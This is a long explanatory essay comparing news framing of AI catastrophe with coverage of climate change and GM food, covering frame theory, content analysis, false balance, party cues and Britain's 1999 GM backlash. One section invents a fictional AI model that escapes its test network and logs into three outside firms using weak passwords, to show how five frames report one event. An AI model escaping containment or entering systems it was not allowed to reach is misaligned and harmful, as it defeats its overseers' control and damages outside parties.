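# How news coverage of AI catastrophe compares with coverage of GM food, nanotechnology and climate change

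## What news frames are and how their effects are measured

News coverage of AI catastrophe deals with the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill people on an enormous scale or take the future out of human control. It reached general newspapers in 2014 with a run of public warnings. Journalists had already covered other subjects as looming dangers: climate change from 1988, genetically modified (GM) food in the 1990s, and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, from about 2000. Researchers sorted and counted much of that coverage and polled its audiences. Some people learned from it, some turned against the technology or the people issuing the warnings, and many stopped paying attention.

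Researchers explaining those differences usually start from the idea of a frame. The standard definition comes from *Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In Entman's account, a writer frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and giving them prominence, which favors a particular reading. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge and American support for the other side was the remedy. One sentence can contain several of these elements, many sentences contain none, and the frame in a given article may lack one or two.

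A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. Leading politicians had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so reporters could quote both sides fairly and still omit that option.

The best-known demonstration that framing changes choices comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programs would save 200 people on average, but 72% chose A. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same options in terms of deaths. With the certain option, 400 people would die. With the other, there was a one-third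 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option when it was described this way.

That 50-point swing is a poor guide to how much a newspaper can influence its readers, because Kahneman and Tversky used equivalence frames, which put identical information in different words. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, separates these from emphasis frames, which stress different aspects of a subject. News frames are mostly emphasis frames, so two stories with different frames usually contain different facts, and a reader who reacts differently to them may simply be responding to the facts. Some scholars think the concept of a frame has become too vague to use. Graves-Sandriman answers them with four tests from earlier work: a frame must have recognizable conceptual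 and linguistic features, appear often in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher who proposed it.

### The frames of science news

Most researchers who study science news use a list of frames that began with work on nuclear power. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American media had presented nuclear power since the 1940s. *Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021) lists the rival packages they found, including progress, runaway technology, "soft paths" (gentler sources of energy), "not cost-effective" and the devil's bargain, an ambivalent view of the technology. Media convey each package through devices such as metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples and pictures, so a few words or one image can bring the whole package to mind.

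Later researchers extended the scheme to biotechnology and other science disputes. The version below is by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, and most of the examples come from his *Communicating Climate Change* (2009).

| Frame | What the story is mainly about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | A better life, or a solution to a problem | "Atoms for peace", President Eisenhower's slogan of 1953 |
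| Economic development | Investment, markets, competitiveness | Electricity "too cheap to meter" |
| Morality and ethics | Right and wrong, and limits people should respect | A religious duty to care for the Earth |
| Scientific uncertainty | What experts know, dispute or agree on | Arguments over whether humans drive climate change |
| Pandora's box | A technology that nobody can control once it is out | *Time* magazine's "Nuclear Nightmare" cover of 1979 |
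| Accountability | Who controls a technology, who profits, who answers for harm | The nuclear industry as a "powerful special interest" |
| Middle way | A third path between opposed camps | Nuclear power as a route to energy independence, 2001 |
| Conflict and strategy | Who is winning, and by what tactics | Political reporting on the fight over climate bills |

Nisbet stresses that any frame can hold arguments on either side. Promoters of nuclear power used the economic frame in the 1950s, and in the 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, used the same frame to argue that reactors cost too much. Nisbet and Scheufele, in *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, put both the call for precaution and the fatalist view that action is futile under the Pandora's box frame. These lead readers to opposite conclusions, and a researcher who records only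 "Pandora's box" can't tell which of them an article expressed.

Three more terms come up often in arguments about AI. A catastrophe frame presents an issue mainly as a threat of mass death, collapse or extinction. On the radio segment *Blinded with Science*, from WNYC Studios, Nisbet used that name and "Pandora's Box frame" interchangeably, but a story can use the first frame without the second. A story about an asteroid that engineers know how to deflect is one example. A present-harm frame stresses damage already happening to identifiable people, such as lost jobs. A counter-frame is a rival frame offered in reply, for instance that a warning is a hoax or a sales pitch by the company that issued it.

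### One event under five frames

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, is testing an AI model on what its engineers believe is a sealed network. The model gets out through a misconfigured connection and logs in to computers at three outside firms, using weak passwords. Engineers notice after forty minutes and shut the test down. No data is lost. Calder informs the three firms nine days later, while a legislature is debating an AI safety bill. Five reporters could write the following accounts without inventing any facts about the event.

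| Frame | Headline | Opening line |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | AI test finds holes that hackers missed | Three firms are replacing weak passwords after an AI model exposed them in minutes, a skill that could one day protect hospitals. |
| Scientific uncertainty | Did Calder's model "escape"? Experts disagree | Researchers are divided over whether a model that left its test network was pursuing a plan or following an open connection. |
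| Pandora's box | It got out once. Next time it may not come back | An AI model broke out of a sealed test and into three companies, and its makers took forty minutes to notice. |
| Accountability | Calder kept quiet for nine days about AI break-in | Calder's AI entered three firms' computers, and for nine days the company told none of them. |
| Conflict and strategy | Calder breach hands safety camp a weapon | Supporters of the AI safety bill seized on a botched test yesterday, putting the industry's allies on the defensive. |

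Entman's four functions show how much these versions differ. In the accountability version, the problem is the silence, the cause is Calder's management, the judgement is that the firms had a right to know, and the obvious remedy is a duty to report. In the Pandora's box version, the problem is the technology itself, and the opening no longer mentions the wrongly set connection, which was an ordinary, fixable mistake. Readers would learn very little about what happened from the conflict version. A reporter could not honestly write a present-harm version, since nobody in this story has been hurt. The facts limit a reporter's choice of frame, which is one reason coverage of a technology changes when its first victims appear.

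### Counting frames in coverage

Researchers use content analysis to find out which frames dominate news coverage. They sample articles, write a codebook that defines each frame, and have at least two people separately apply it to some of the same articles to check whether they identify the same frames.

Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social*, implications, used Nisbet's eight frames in this way. They searched two databases for items on AI in medical screening and diagnosis from April 2019 to March 2020. To stop any one weekday or news event from dominating, they picked 42 days at random, six Mondays, six Tuesdays and so on. Of 1,017 items, 136 survived the removal of duplicates and irrelevant matches. Both authors coded the first 25 and agreed on 89% of their decisions. That figure flatters them a little, because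 two coders who nearly always answer "absent" for a rare frame will agree by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Frost and Carter's kappa was 0.66, which they consider moderate to substantial agreement. That value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 68%. The social progress frame appeared in 131 of the 136 items, economic development in 59, Pandora's box in six and accountability in five.

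Findings depend a good deal on which articles a study samples. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, coded 399 articles on AI of every kind from five newspapers between 2009 and 2018, and found at least one benefit in 53% and at least one risk in 48%. Frost and Carter's results alone would suggest that the press hardly mentioned risks. Chuan and colleagues also counted more negative articles in the later years, but the total number of articles was rising steeply, so the count doesn't show that the negative share grew. A larger study of British and American news from 1980 to 2020, cited by Graves-Sandriman, found that the tone grew more positive.

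Software can now sort far more text than people can. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used it to group 3,098 articles by the words they had in common. But shared vocabulary tends to reveal topics rather than frames. "AI in health care" is a topic, and a writer can put it under any of the eight frames. Graves-Sandriman complains that several studies, including Nguyen and Hekman's, present lists of topics as if they were frames.

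Even an accurate content analysis describes only the text. Entman warned that finding a frame in an article does not guarantee that it influences readers, who have their own beliefs and may not read the article. Editors also respond to their audience, so public opinion may be driving coverage. Chuan and colleagues state that they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion.

### Testing what coverage does to people

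A survey experiment can show whether a frame causes people to answer differently. Researchers might randomly assign 1,000 people to read the Pandora's box story about Calder, another 1,000 to read the accountability story and a third 1,000 to read an article about gardening. The groups differ only by chance and by what they read, so any large gap in their answers afterwards comes from the text. The result applies only to that text and those people, and usually only to the next few minutes. Outside the experiment, people may not finish the article, and they may see a counter-frame within the hour. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to interview the same people again weeks later.

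Polls before and after a wave of coverage can track opinion as people follow real news over months, but they have no control group. After the 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima in Japan, Perko, Turcanu and Geenen's *The Fukushima Accident* paired a content analysis of two Belgian newspapers over two months with more than 1,000 personal interviews about nuclear energy. Researchers using such a design can show that opinion changed when coverage did, but they can't easily separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the meltdowns themselves. Framing effects are even harder to isolate for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, because *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a reactor accident and an industry cover-up, had opened shortly before. According to Nisbet, the accountability frame had been spreading since the mid-1970s, and the film amplified the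 runaway frame. Attributing the change in nuclear power's image to a frame requires estimating how much of that change the accident would have caused anyway.

Researchers can better isolate a frame's effect by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by comparing places where the events were the same but the coverage differed. Even so, rival explanations remain in almost every case. Readers may be responding to a story's tone, since a story about accountability can be written calmly or angrily. They may also be responding to the choice of sources, including false balance, where reporters give two sides equal weight although the evidence strongly favors one. Supporters of a party may be following elite cues, which are signals from its leaders about what to think, regardless of the coverage. And people who use a technology every day can judge it from their own experience as well as from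 the news.

### The issue-attention cycle

Framing alone doesn't explain why public attention to a problem rises and falls. In a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs described five stages that many American public problems go through. At first the problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only specialists care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from what causes the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually entering its second stage. In the last stage, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws created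 when interest was high often continue to operate.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, most likely those that harm a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not dramatic enough to hold an audience for long. He gave no timetable, so the cycle is hard to refute, because almost any rise and fall in coverage will fit it afterwards. It is mainly useful as a reminder that, if attention to most problems fades anyway, a fall after a period of frightening stories is weak evidence that the fear caused it.

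### Measuring the outcomes

Understanding takes the most work to measure, because researchers have to write questions with correct answers. Nguyen and Hekman cite a representative British survey from 2019 in which almost half of respondents had a relatively accurate idea of what AI is, though many held distorted views of its effects. Lasting understanding is accurate knowledge that remains after heavy coverage ends. Measuring it requires asking again at that point, which few researchers do.

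Salience, in opinion research, is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. (Entman uses the same word for the prominence of an item in a text.) The wording of the question greatly affects the answer. Nisbet cites a December 2008 poll that asked Americans what the top priority for the president and Congress should be, and 1% mentioned climate change or the environment. The next month, another pollster read people a list of 20 problems to rate one by one, and 30% called climate change a top priority. Entman points out that a question is itself a small frame, because its wording supplies most of the considerations people use in answering. A pollster who asks about "the risk of human extinction from AI" brings up extinction with people who may not have been thinking about it.

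Backlash is a measurable turn against a technology, a message or the messengers, so detecting it requires data from before and after. Signs of it can include falling sales, votes, new bans, falling trust in scientists, or a growing belief that the media exaggerate. Chuan and colleagues mention earlier research in which people bought less of a product after news of a controversy over the technology behind it, and Nisbet reports a growing belief among Republicans that the media exaggerate climate change. Because that belief can also come from party leaders, finding it in a poll isn't enough to conclude that alarming coverage caused it.

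Fatigue is a decline in attention or response after repeated exposure to an unresolved issue. Counts of articles and online searches can show a decline in attention, but an election or a war can cause the same decline by drawing attention away from the issue. Better evidence comes from people who respond less each time they see the same message, or who tell interviewers they are avoiding the subject.

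Most polls on frightening technologies measure how worried people are instead of any of this. Worry is easy to measure but also easy to misread. Chuan and colleagues note from earlier research that people can form feelings about an unfamiliar technology before they have worked through any information. Fear appeals, messages meant to persuade people by frightening them, may therefore raise worry without adding knowledge. Someone who read only the Pandora's box story about Calder could sincerely answer "very worried" without knowing that the model got out through a badly configured connection, or that someone could have closed it.

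## Climate change as a disputed science story, 1988 to 2009

Climate change became a major American news story in the summer of 1988. In June, during a heat wave and drought in North America, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the planet's recent warmth was not a chance fluctuation. That autumn the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, warned that people might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of the planet itself". George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Both politicians were conservatives, and concern about warming was not yet associated with a particular party.

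The first wave of coverage was fairly accurate. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found in *Balance as bias* that in 1988 and 1989 most articles in leading American newspapers on the cause of warming stressed the human contribution, as climate scientists did. Reporters also wrote about remedies. Senators introduced two bills soon after Hansen testified, and the nuclear industry offered its reactors as a way to cut emissions.

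Newspapers cited scientists most often in 1988, but by 1989 and 1990 they cited government officials more. Trumbo (1996), in *Constructing climate change*, analyzed a decade of articles from five national newspapers and linked this change to the content of the coverage. Scientists tended to appear in passages on what the problem was and what caused it, while politicians and interest groups tended to appear in passages on who was right and what to do. These four topics correspond to Entman's four functions of a frame. As officials overtook scientists, readers probably got less explanation and more argument over policy.

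Katherine McComas and James Shanahan, in *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change* (1999), coded articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 1995. Reporters wrote more about dangers and consequences while coverage was growing, and more about controversy among scientists once it had leveled off. They also wrote more about the cost of dealing with warming as coverage leveled off and fell. This fits Downs's cycle, in which people learn what a solution would cost and lose interest. Reporters may also have turned to scientific disagreement because they needed something new to say about a danger that readers already knew about.

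### False balance

Boykoff and Boykoff studied how often newspapers presented the cause of warming as an open question. They searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that contained "global warming", leaving out editorials and letters. The search produced 3,543 stories. They sampled 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to warming.

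| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Share of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented only the argument that it exists | 20 | 5.9% |
| Presented both sides but stressed that it exists | 120 | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 179 | 52.6% |
| Presented both sides but stressed the doubts | 21 | 6.2% |

Articles that leaned toward the doubters were rare. The trouble was the third row, because scientists were not evenly divided. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, published its first major assessment in August 1990, and by then newspapers had already moved to balanced accounts. Boykoff and Boykoff compared the press with the scientific consensus year by year, and found no statistically significant gap in 1988 or 1989 and a significant one in every year from 1990 to 2002. (The 53% applies only to articles that took up the question. Balanced articles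 were 28% of the whole sample.)

In a 1995 *Washington Post* article, for example, the reporter described the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country of low islands threatened by rising seas. The article then turned to Piers Corbyn, a British forecaster, who predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". Corbyn also said there was "no evidence for global warming", which contradicted the IPCC's assessments. Readers could not tell from the passage that those assessments supported one view and that the other had very little support.

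The norm of balance has a sensible origin. When two parties disagree about a tax, a reporter who gives each side's best argument protects readers from the reporter's own opinions. On factual questions, balance often becomes what the communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called a surrogate for checking whether claims are valid, since a reporter on deadline usually can't evaluate a climate model but can telephone someone who disagrees with it. Readers then tend to take the number of voices in the article as a guide to the number of experts on each side. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) cites research putting agreement among the relevant scientists at 97%, which an article quoting one scientist for and one against makes look like 50%.

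An experiment suggests that readers do draw this kind of conclusion. Derek Koehler, in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling lopsided issues from evenly divided ones. Adding the correct numbers to a balanced article may therefore not be enough to correct readers' impression of expert opinion.

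Some sources also had a reason to exploit the norm of balance. A draft plan leaked in 1998 came from a group of people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organizations, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's Washington office. They proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists, training them in public relations and spending $600,000 on media relations. One of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A campaign like this can work without convincing reporters, as long as it gives them a second side to quote.

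Boykoff and Boykoff made a further claim that is harder to defend. They coded 367 articles for what the articles presented as the right response to warming, and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because they said scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. The science journalist John Fleck objected on his blog, Inkstain (2008), that they had confused what the science says with what ought to be done about it, though he accepted that they had found significant problems in reporting on the science. His objection seems right, because the choice between voluntary and compulsory limits depends partly on costs and values, and scientists have no special authority over those. The objection doesn't apply to their first measure, because whether humans are warming the planet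 is a factual question.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, one of the lobby groups that Boykoff and Boykoff named as influencing American policy, replied in *Journalistic Balancing Act* that the two researchers were making "a case for censorship". Their coding scheme doesn't support that reading, because every article in the category they considered closest to the science, the second row of the table, presented both sides.

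### How far newspapers corrected it

Other researchers kept citing the 2004 figures as evidence of a current problem, and McAllister and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, checked whether it still was one. They sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently. Of the 2,662 articles that discussed the causes of climate change, 90% presented humans as a significant cause, in line with the consensus. About 6% gave natural variation equal weight, and 4% denied or played down the human role.

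McAllister and colleagues changed the earlier study's sample by including letters and editorials, dropping the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and adding four countries. But the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were in both samples, and in the later one their accurate shares were 91% and 94%. In the earlier sample, the two table rows that lean toward a human cause add up to 41% for all four newspapers. Differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap that large. An intermediate study by Maxwell Boykoff helps to date the change. He found that American newspapers still diverged significantly from the consensus in 2003 and 2004, and that the divergence declined in 2005 and 2006. He found no significant divergence in the British newspapers he examined over those four years.

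Several right-leaning newspapers fell below the average. The accurate share was about 71% at Canada's *National Post* and at Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph*, and 73% at Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday*, compared with 97% at the *Toronto Star* and 95% at the *Guardian* and *Observer*.

An article can also be accurate about the cause of warming and still rely heavily on opponents of climate action. In *The Diffusion of a Debate*, Wetts used plagiarism-detection software to trace wording from press releases into the news, using a random sample of 1,768 releases on climate change that American businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups issued from 1985 to 2013. In a related 2020 paper covering three national newspapers, Wetts found that releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. The norm of balance may therefore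 have kept helping opponents of climate action after reporters stopped treating the basic science as an open question.

### The split between the parties

Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on climate change as coverage became more accurate, which suggests that false balance was not the main reason Americans doubted it. In *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap used Gallup polls to track the share of people who thought the effects of warming had already begun. Between 2001 and 2010, that share fell from about half to under a third among Republicans and rose from 60% to about 70% among Democrats.

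The overall share of people who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. The scientific evidence did not weaken after 2007, and McAllister and colleagues found that about 90% of relevant articles were accurate in each year from 2007 to 2009, so something other than weaker evidence or less accurate coverage must explain most of the fall.

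Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, examined what influenced public concern about climate change. They combined 74 surveys, with more than 84,000 respondents, into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. They needed an index because six polling organizations had asked 14 different questions, and differences in wording can look like changes in opinion. They then tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy groups' activities or elite cues. They measured elite cues using press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills and the number of hearings. They also controlled for the state of the economy, oil prices and American war deaths.

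In the university's account, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate change* (2012), the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, then climbed to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007. During that rise, prominent Republican senators, including John McCain, were working with Democrats on climate legislation, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards. By the end of 2008 the index was back below 45. Republicans in Congress were voting against environmental measures more often by then, and the financial crisis had begun. Brulle and colleagues concluded that cues from political leaders and the economy had the largest effects, while scientific information had very little effect and weather extremes had none. Media coverage also mattered, but its volume depended largely on politicians' actions and the economy.

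That last finding changes what journalists can be blamed for. If members of Congress hold hearings and reporters cover them, concern will rise along with coverage even when the hearings are the cause. Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, estimated how much of politicians' influence reaches the public through the news and how much by other routes. Using data from 2001 to 2013, they again found that coverage was largely a product of elite cues and economic conditions, and that scientific information had no effect on concern, but this time weather had some influence. In a separate analysis by party, Carmichael and colleagues (2017) found that extreme weather did not raise concern among either Democrats or Republicans, so the evidence on weather is unsettled.

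The 2012 result is tentative. It rests on nine years of quarterly data, only 36 data points, and two of the biggest changes in that period, the recession and the hardening of Republican opposition, happened together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Brulle and colleagues also report in a note that when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of their factors remained statistically significant. They argue that this step can hide real effects when the factors follow trends, and they cite statisticians who agree. Still, the ranking of causes depends on a technical choice that another researcher might have made differently. Some of the influence may also run from voters to Congress, since politicians read polls.

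### Whose cues, and who supplied them?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters became skeptical of climate change in large part because of messages from Democrats. They built measures of climate skepticism from nearly 200 polls, by quarter for 2001 to 2014 and by year back to 1986, and used software to count each party's messages in news coverage. Skepticism moved with these messages, especially those from Democrats. Republicans who kept seeing Democrats talk about climate change appear to have concluded that it was a Democratic cause, and to have backed away from the science as well as the politicians. An experiment on party cues that Merkley and Stecula ran with 3,000 Americans recruited online supported their account.

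In this kind of backlash, people reject a message because of who delivers it. Brulle and colleagues associate Gore's film with rising concern in the country as a whole. By Merkley and Stecula's reasoning, the film could also have led Republicans to discount the problem, because the warning came from a former Democratic vice president. Both can be true, since concern can rise nationally while Republicans become more dismissive.

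Comparing climate change with evolution helps separate the effect of party cues from a general distrust of science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives absorbed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no bearing on their rejection of evolution. Scientists agree on both subjects, but elites argued constantly only about climate change. Tesler also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and found that opinion on warming varied with how common ideological cues were. The usual explanation, given in Deborah Guber's *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017), is that few people can assess climate science themselves, so they rely on the position of a party they trust, often with little regard for its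 accuracy.

Organized denial is the explanation hardest to separate from party cues, because the two overlap. Boykoff and Boykoff note that the officials who displaced scientists in the news in 1989 and 1990 often used the findings of skeptics. If an industry group persuades a senator and the senator persuades voters, the group's influence will appear in a statistical model as the senator's. Evidence that party cues were powerful therefore doesn't rule out an important role for the people who helped to write them. The leaked plan of 1998 is good evidence of what the industry's allies intended, and Wetts's result suggests that opponents of climate action were effective at getting into newspapers. It remains unclear how much they changed public opinion, either directly or through politicians.

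Partisan television may also help explain the fall in Republican concern. According to a briefing from the Scholars Strategy Network, Fox News viewers heard little about climate change until 2007, and then heard that it was a hoax. The timing matches the fall in concern, and neither of the newspaper studies described above would have detected this coverage. But Fox may have attracted viewers who were already turning skeptical.

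In November 2009 somebody published hacked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in Britain, which critics presented as proof of misconduct and called "Climategate". McAllister and colleagues found that the share of accurate newspaper articles fell from 91% in 2009 to 82% in 2010, the lowest in the 15 years they studied, and that both balanced and denying articles increased. A disappointing UN climate summit in Copenhagen came within weeks of the leak, so the emails may not have caused all of this decline. They can't explain the main fall in public concern, which had happened by the end of 2008. They could have reduced trust in climate scientists, which the index of concern did not measure.

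Of these explanations, party cues best fit the timing and pattern of the split, and they have experimental support. The recession probably explains part of the general decline, but it is less clear why it would raise the share of Democrats who thought warming had begun. False balance left Americans poorly informed in the 1990s, but it does not explain well why the divide widened after most newspapers had dropped the practice.

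### Telling people that scientists agree

One proposed remedy is to state the consensus outright, for example by telling people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Supporters expect people who underestimate the agreement to correct their estimate, then become more convinced themselves, worry more and finally support action.

Fleck had doubted the premise early on, pointing in Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) to surveys in which the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. That was a fair point against the claim that balanced reporting had left most people ignorant. But people can accept that the climate is changing and still misjudge how far scientists agree, and consensus messages are meant to correct that misjudgment.

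The largest test came from Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They randomly assigned 10,527 people in 27 countries to read a consensus message or to a control group. They report effects as Cohen's d:

d = (average in the message group − average in the control group) / standard deviation

The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were 0.06 to 0.10, or about 52% to 54% on the same scale. The effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish clearly from zero, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that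 scientists also agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

The large first effect partly measures recall, since people had just read the number they were asked to estimate. The later effects in the sequence were weak. The message did not provoke a backlash, though, and it worked better on people who had less trust in climate scientists and on people with right-leaning views, perhaps because they had more to correct. The participants were online volunteers and not representative of each country. Still, a single sentence is very easy to add to an article, so even a small effect could make it worthwhile.

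For *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood gave Americans articles to read and questioned them repeatedly over several weeks. Science reporting immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Republicans. The gains then faded, and reading a skeptical opinion piece could cancel them. Stories about the parties fighting over climate change did not cancel the gains, which is a little surprising given the evidence on party cues.

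The speaker's identity may matter more than the number. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, varied the party of the person correcting a false claim about the consensus. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest, persuaded people most. In 2007, reporters could quote McCain and other Republican senators who were arguing for climate legislation, but by 2010 they found fewer such speakers.

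## GM food: quiet approval, the British backlash and its long effects, 1990s to 2026

American newspapers covered genetic engineering mostly as good news during the same period that they presented the cause of global warming as an open question. Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, analyzed articles in the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and found the coverage overwhelmingly positive, with heavy emphasis on scientific progress and economic prospects. Coverage rose sharply when scientists made a major announcement, then fell again. Reporters did not write much more about ethics and controversy until the late 1990s, during a debate over cloning. Biotechnology includes medicine, so some of the favorable coverage was about possible treatments rather than food.

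Companies make genetically modified (GM) crops by transferring genes into them from other plants, bacteria or viruses. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate the resulting foods as products, without special rules for how they were made. Under that policy, officials approved the Flavr Savr, a tomato with a longer shelf life, in 1994 without requiring a label. Most Americans would have read little about these decisions. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, counted fewer than 20 articles a year on GM crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* combined for most of the 1990s. *Structuring public debate on biotechnology* (1994) describes newspaper coverage that relied heavily on institutional sources and addressed a narrow range of issues. Focus group participants who read such coverage tried to understand biotechnology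 by comparing it with other developments, some of them unrelated.

Britain was also fairly favorable to GM food at first. Coverage between 1973 and 1996 was plentiful and generally positive, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a report for Parliament's science office. Shoppers bought cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste. Most people thought the benefits of GM food slightly outweighed the risks.

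### How Britain turned

Two unrelated events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that its most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. In the autumn, North American soya began arriving with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Shoppers could avoid GM tomato paste because it was labeled, but manufacturers put soya in so many processed foods that most people would soon be eating GM ingredients whether they wanted to or not.

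Opposition grew during 1998. In April the frozen food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products. In June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on growing GM crops, and in July English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. In August Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. He had not published the experiment or submitted it for peer review, and the institute suspended him. The suspension gave reporters a second story, about the treatment of a scientist who had raised an alarm.

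Early in February 1999 the Conservative opposition leader, William Hague, called for a moratorium on GM crops and foods. The Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, refused, and the parties' long-standing agreement on biotechnology ended. The *Daily Mail* launched an explicit campaign on February 6. The next day the *Independent on Sunday* followed with a front page that described modified crops as "out of control". An environmental organization arranged a letter from about 20 scientists in support of Pusztai, which the *Guardian* published on February 12. GM food was then the lead story in the national press, radio and television for eight to ten days.

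The campaigning newspapers combined two of the frames in Nisbet's list. "Frankenstein food" and "out of control" belong to the Pandora's box frame. The other frame concerned who was profiting and who had influence. The *Daily Mail* claimed that biotechnology companies had sponsored Labour Party conferences, and several papers accused the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, of a conflict of interest. The *Guardian* wrongly identified a gene whose patent rights Sainsbury controlled as the one Pusztai had used. Refuting Pusztai wouldn't have been enough to end the controversy, because a reader could doubt his rat experiment and still object to a minister with a financial interest in the technology.

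Durant and Lindsey found that the division between British newspapers that campaigned and those that did not mattered more in this debate than the usual one between sensational tabloids and sober broadsheets. On February 16 the tabloid *Mirror* called Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate GM food. The *Daily Telegraph*, which rarely supported Labour, reported that he had given GM foods his "blessing". Before February, about a third of the items in campaigning papers were commentary, compared with none in the others. The campaigning papers also raised most of the new issues first, and the others then reported on them. The campaigners included the *Guardian* and the *Mirror* on the left and the *Daily Mail* on the right, so readers did not get the consistent party cues that Americans were getting on climate change.

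Political journalists wrote 45% of the news articles on the two days when the story broke, and science correspondents wrote none. During the following week, science and technology correspondents wrote 10%. Many scientists complained that the coverage was unscientific, but newspapers mostly did not treat GM food as a science story.

Ministers tried to calm the public but sometimes made things worse. In April the cabinet minister Jack Cunningham accused the media of "mass hysteria". In May, as Farmers Weekly reported in *Government plot to push GM food* (1999), newspapers claimed that the government had a secret group for countering criticism of GM food. They cited a leaked letter that apparently showed ministers trying to get an "independent" scientist onto a BBC radio program. The reports gave more reason for distrust to critics who already suspected the government of siding with industry.

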